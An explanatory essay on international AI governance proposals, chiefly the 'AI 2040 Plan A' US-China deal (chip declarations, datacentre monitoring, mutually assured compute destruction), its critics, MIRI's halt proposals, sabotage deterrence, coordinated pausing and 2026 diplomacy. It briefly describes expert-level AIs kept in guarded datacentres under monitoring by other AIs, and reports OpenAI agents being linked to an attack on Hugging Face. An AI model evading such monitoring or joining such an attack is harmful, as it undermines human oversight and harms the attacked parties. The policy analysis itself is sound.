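Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips sit in datacentres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide. In the plan, companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, declare their holdings first. Within a year, inspectors account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, the equivalent of about 2,800 H100s. They fail to trace about 1% of sales. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

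By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other isn't hiding more than about 1% of AI computing power. The declaration threshold implies a world total of 280 million H100-equivalents, so 1% would be 2.8 million. Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5%. The team calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have far less computing power than the visible projects.

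Besides finding the chips, inspectors must know what each datacentre is doing with them. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations that are developing it, so he knows the field but isn't neutral. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new datacentre.

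Installing the devices takes more time, because each country has to fit them in the other's existing datacentres. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that government and industry start with prototypes, shared hardware for testing and a single datacentre that outsiders can fully verify.

These lead times leave little room for delay. If engineers took two years and started only when the president made the offer in early 2029, they would finish in early 2031, just as superintelligence arrived on the default path. To have the technology ready for the offer, they would have to start by early 2027. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the president in the story takes office. A two-year project would have to begin by December 2026 to finish by then.

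Cheating also gets easier as algorithms improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten, and inspectors could not find every pair of chips. Plan A is meant to slow this down by steering companies towards larger training runs instead of better algorithms. If that halved the pace of improvement, the same run would still need only about 400 chips after ten years.

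### Open research and concentrated power

When training resumes in 2030, companies have to publish almost everything about how they train their models. Customers' conversations stay private. The team also recommends against publishing the weights of the best models, because criminals could remove the safeguards and a secret project could use the weights to catch up. On the plan's default path, AI goes from beating top experts to superintelligence in two months.

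Open research lets rivals and auditors see whether a company is using a dangerous method or training its AI to obey one person. It also makes secret discoveries less profitable, and it lets companies in many countries catch up. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. But if regulators find that a published method is dangerous, people will still know how to use it, and regulators can enforce a ban only on computers they know about.

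The plan relies on this openness to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Critics worry that openness won't be enough, since the plan gives two governments control over the most important technology in the world. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan details how each country can watch and threaten the other but hardly explains how they make decisions together. Without an agreed procedure, for example, each increase in the shared ceiling on capability could require a new negotiation.

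In the discussion that followed, a member of the team accepted that governments could turn Plan A into something more authoritarian, but replied that this is also true of the alternatives, and that Plan A at least spreads advanced AI across more companies and countries and lets the public see more of it. That is a fair answer to critics who prefer the present race, but the procedure is still missing. The team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it is especially uncertain about how the United States would govern itself under the plan.

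### Destroying computing power if the deal fails

While the agreement holds, companies keep building datacentres. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, more than 200 times as many as when inspectors began counting. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before.

Plan A would discourage violations through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that broke the agreement would lose its new computing power. China would build its new datacentres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese datacentres, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. The United States would do the same with its datacentres in Mongolia. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that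 deliberately exposed datacentres could tempt a country to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would work. He uses the team's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes runaway AI improvement about five times as fast. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so runaway improvement would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. A government that took a few days to confirm a violation and choose a response could easily be too late.

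A country might also choose not to respond to cheating. As with nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation would keep it from destroying the cheat's datacentres, because it would lose its own. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, it might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In 2040 it has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, safe from the threat, and the United States has ten times as many of these as China. If both sides destroyed everything else, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

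Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without waiting for a human decision. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone had time to check it. He would prefer to start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to give up existing ones. The drawbacks are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily and may produce AI whose reasoning is harder to read.

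The team wants the extra computing power because it can also make AI safer. The team estimates that Plan A would give safety researchers 200,000 times as much computing power as they would have in a race. But Thomas Larsen, who led the project, accepts that building all these datacentres is a good idea only if verification and destruction are reliable and rapid scaling has large benefits. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also says that the argument fails if any of these conditions is false.

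### Slowing down or stopping

The two governments could avoid this build-up by stopping AI development altogether. The plan expresses some sympathy for an indefinite halt and says one might be better than its own proposal. It recommends against a halt on the expectation that any treaty will eventually break down, and that researchers would have made less progress on safety when the race resumed.

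The history of arms control supports that expectation, but it doesn't show clearly how long a deal would last. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A requires the deal to hold from 2029 to 2040. If deals fail at a constant rate, the chance of one surviving ten years is 72% if they last 30 years on average, and under 1% if they last two.

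For that reason, Plan A moves as fast as seems safe. During the pause that starts in 2035, AI systems as capable as top human experts work on how to make superintelligence trustworthy. They run in guarded datacentres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. If the problem is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts the plan.

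Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks Plan A probably wouldn't work as written. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes his prediction that people working with AI on alignment would settle on wrong answers. Soares still sees some value in trying it, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

MIRI prefers to stop much earlier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its 2025 report, compares four scenarios:

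- In **Off Switch and Halt**, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them to stop frontier development.
- In **US National Project**, the US government races to build superintelligence and control it alone.
- In **Light-Touch**, private companies carry on with little regulation.
- In **Threat of Sabotage**, countries deter each other from dangerous projects by threatening to disrupt them.

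MIRI favours the first. Governments can build an off switch before they agree that they need a halt, and then act quickly once they do. MIRI later drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely, however long that took. MIRI believed that the draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. It also acknowledged that the political will didn't yet exist.

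A halt gives up more of AI's benefits than a slowdown. MIRI concedes this, and also that a halt would hurt industry, end the US lead and carry some risk of authoritarian rule, though it thinks that risk is smaller than on the present course. Plan A argues that progress under its slowdown would still feel very fast. In its scenario, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, seriously doubts that this is realistic. A weaker version of the argument doesn't need such growth. Kokotajlo expects that even freezing AI at its 2026 abilities would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years.

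### Deterrence and pauses among companies

Some proposals don't need a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing datacentres. The threat of sabotage would deter countries from trying. The three think such a standoff could be stable if countries make clear in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

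Governments could start deterrence sooner than Plan A, because it requires no signed agreement. But a government has to detect a rival's dangerous project before it can stop it, and an AI company's research looks much the same from outside whether it is routine or reckless. A mistaken attack could start a war. Deterrence also differs from the sabotage option in Lifland's table, in which the United States attacks Chinese projects to extend its own lead. Plan A rates that option significantly worse than either an agreement or a halt, mainly because of the risk of war.

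Companies could also agree among themselves. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A company whose model fails the tests would pause the relevant work and notify the others, which would pause similar work. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. The pauses could be voluntary, or they could be required by a contract between the companies, a shared auditor they hire, or a law.

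A few companies could quickly begin an agreement to pause if tests found dangerous abilities, but competition law might forbid it. A company that expected to pause alone might also avoid looking for those abilities. A shared auditor would help, since the company being tested wouldn't decide whether it had failed.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What must exist first | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
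| Plan A | The United States and China, then most other countries | Records of chips, inspectors and a way to detect training | About ten years, or longer if alignment is unsolved |
| MIRI's Off Switch and Halt | The countries that could build frontier AI | Technical and legal means to stop it everywhere | No fixed end |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition that includes the United States and China | Ways to track chips and check their use | Until superintelligence can be developed safely |
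| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody, though rivals must believe the threat | Good intelligence and the ability to disrupt a project | As long as the threat is believable |
| Coordinated pausing | Leading AI companies | Shared tests and a rule for when a model fails | Until safeguards are ready |

### What happened in 2026

In late July, more than 1,000 AI company employees called for international pacing in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging because companies had previously planned to race.

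The first step between governments came on 25 September, 66 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' statements. The statements match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and Beijing calls it AI. The passages on AI don't include the inspections and declarations of chips that Plan A begins with.

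This was faster than the eight months between the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline agreement of 1963, but the two governments had so far agreed only to create a channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

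The United States has no such national system, and California doesn't have to pass on the reports it receives. A channel between governments can't make up for slow detection either. In July, OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and until then the US government couldn't have told anyone where the attack came from.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit may have achieved close to the most that US-China relations allow. Trump doesn't want to share the US lead with China, and he vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. A president with those views is unlikely to propose Plan A, though in the story nobody needs to propose it until 2029.

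In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the incident channel, almost seven weeks after announcing it.
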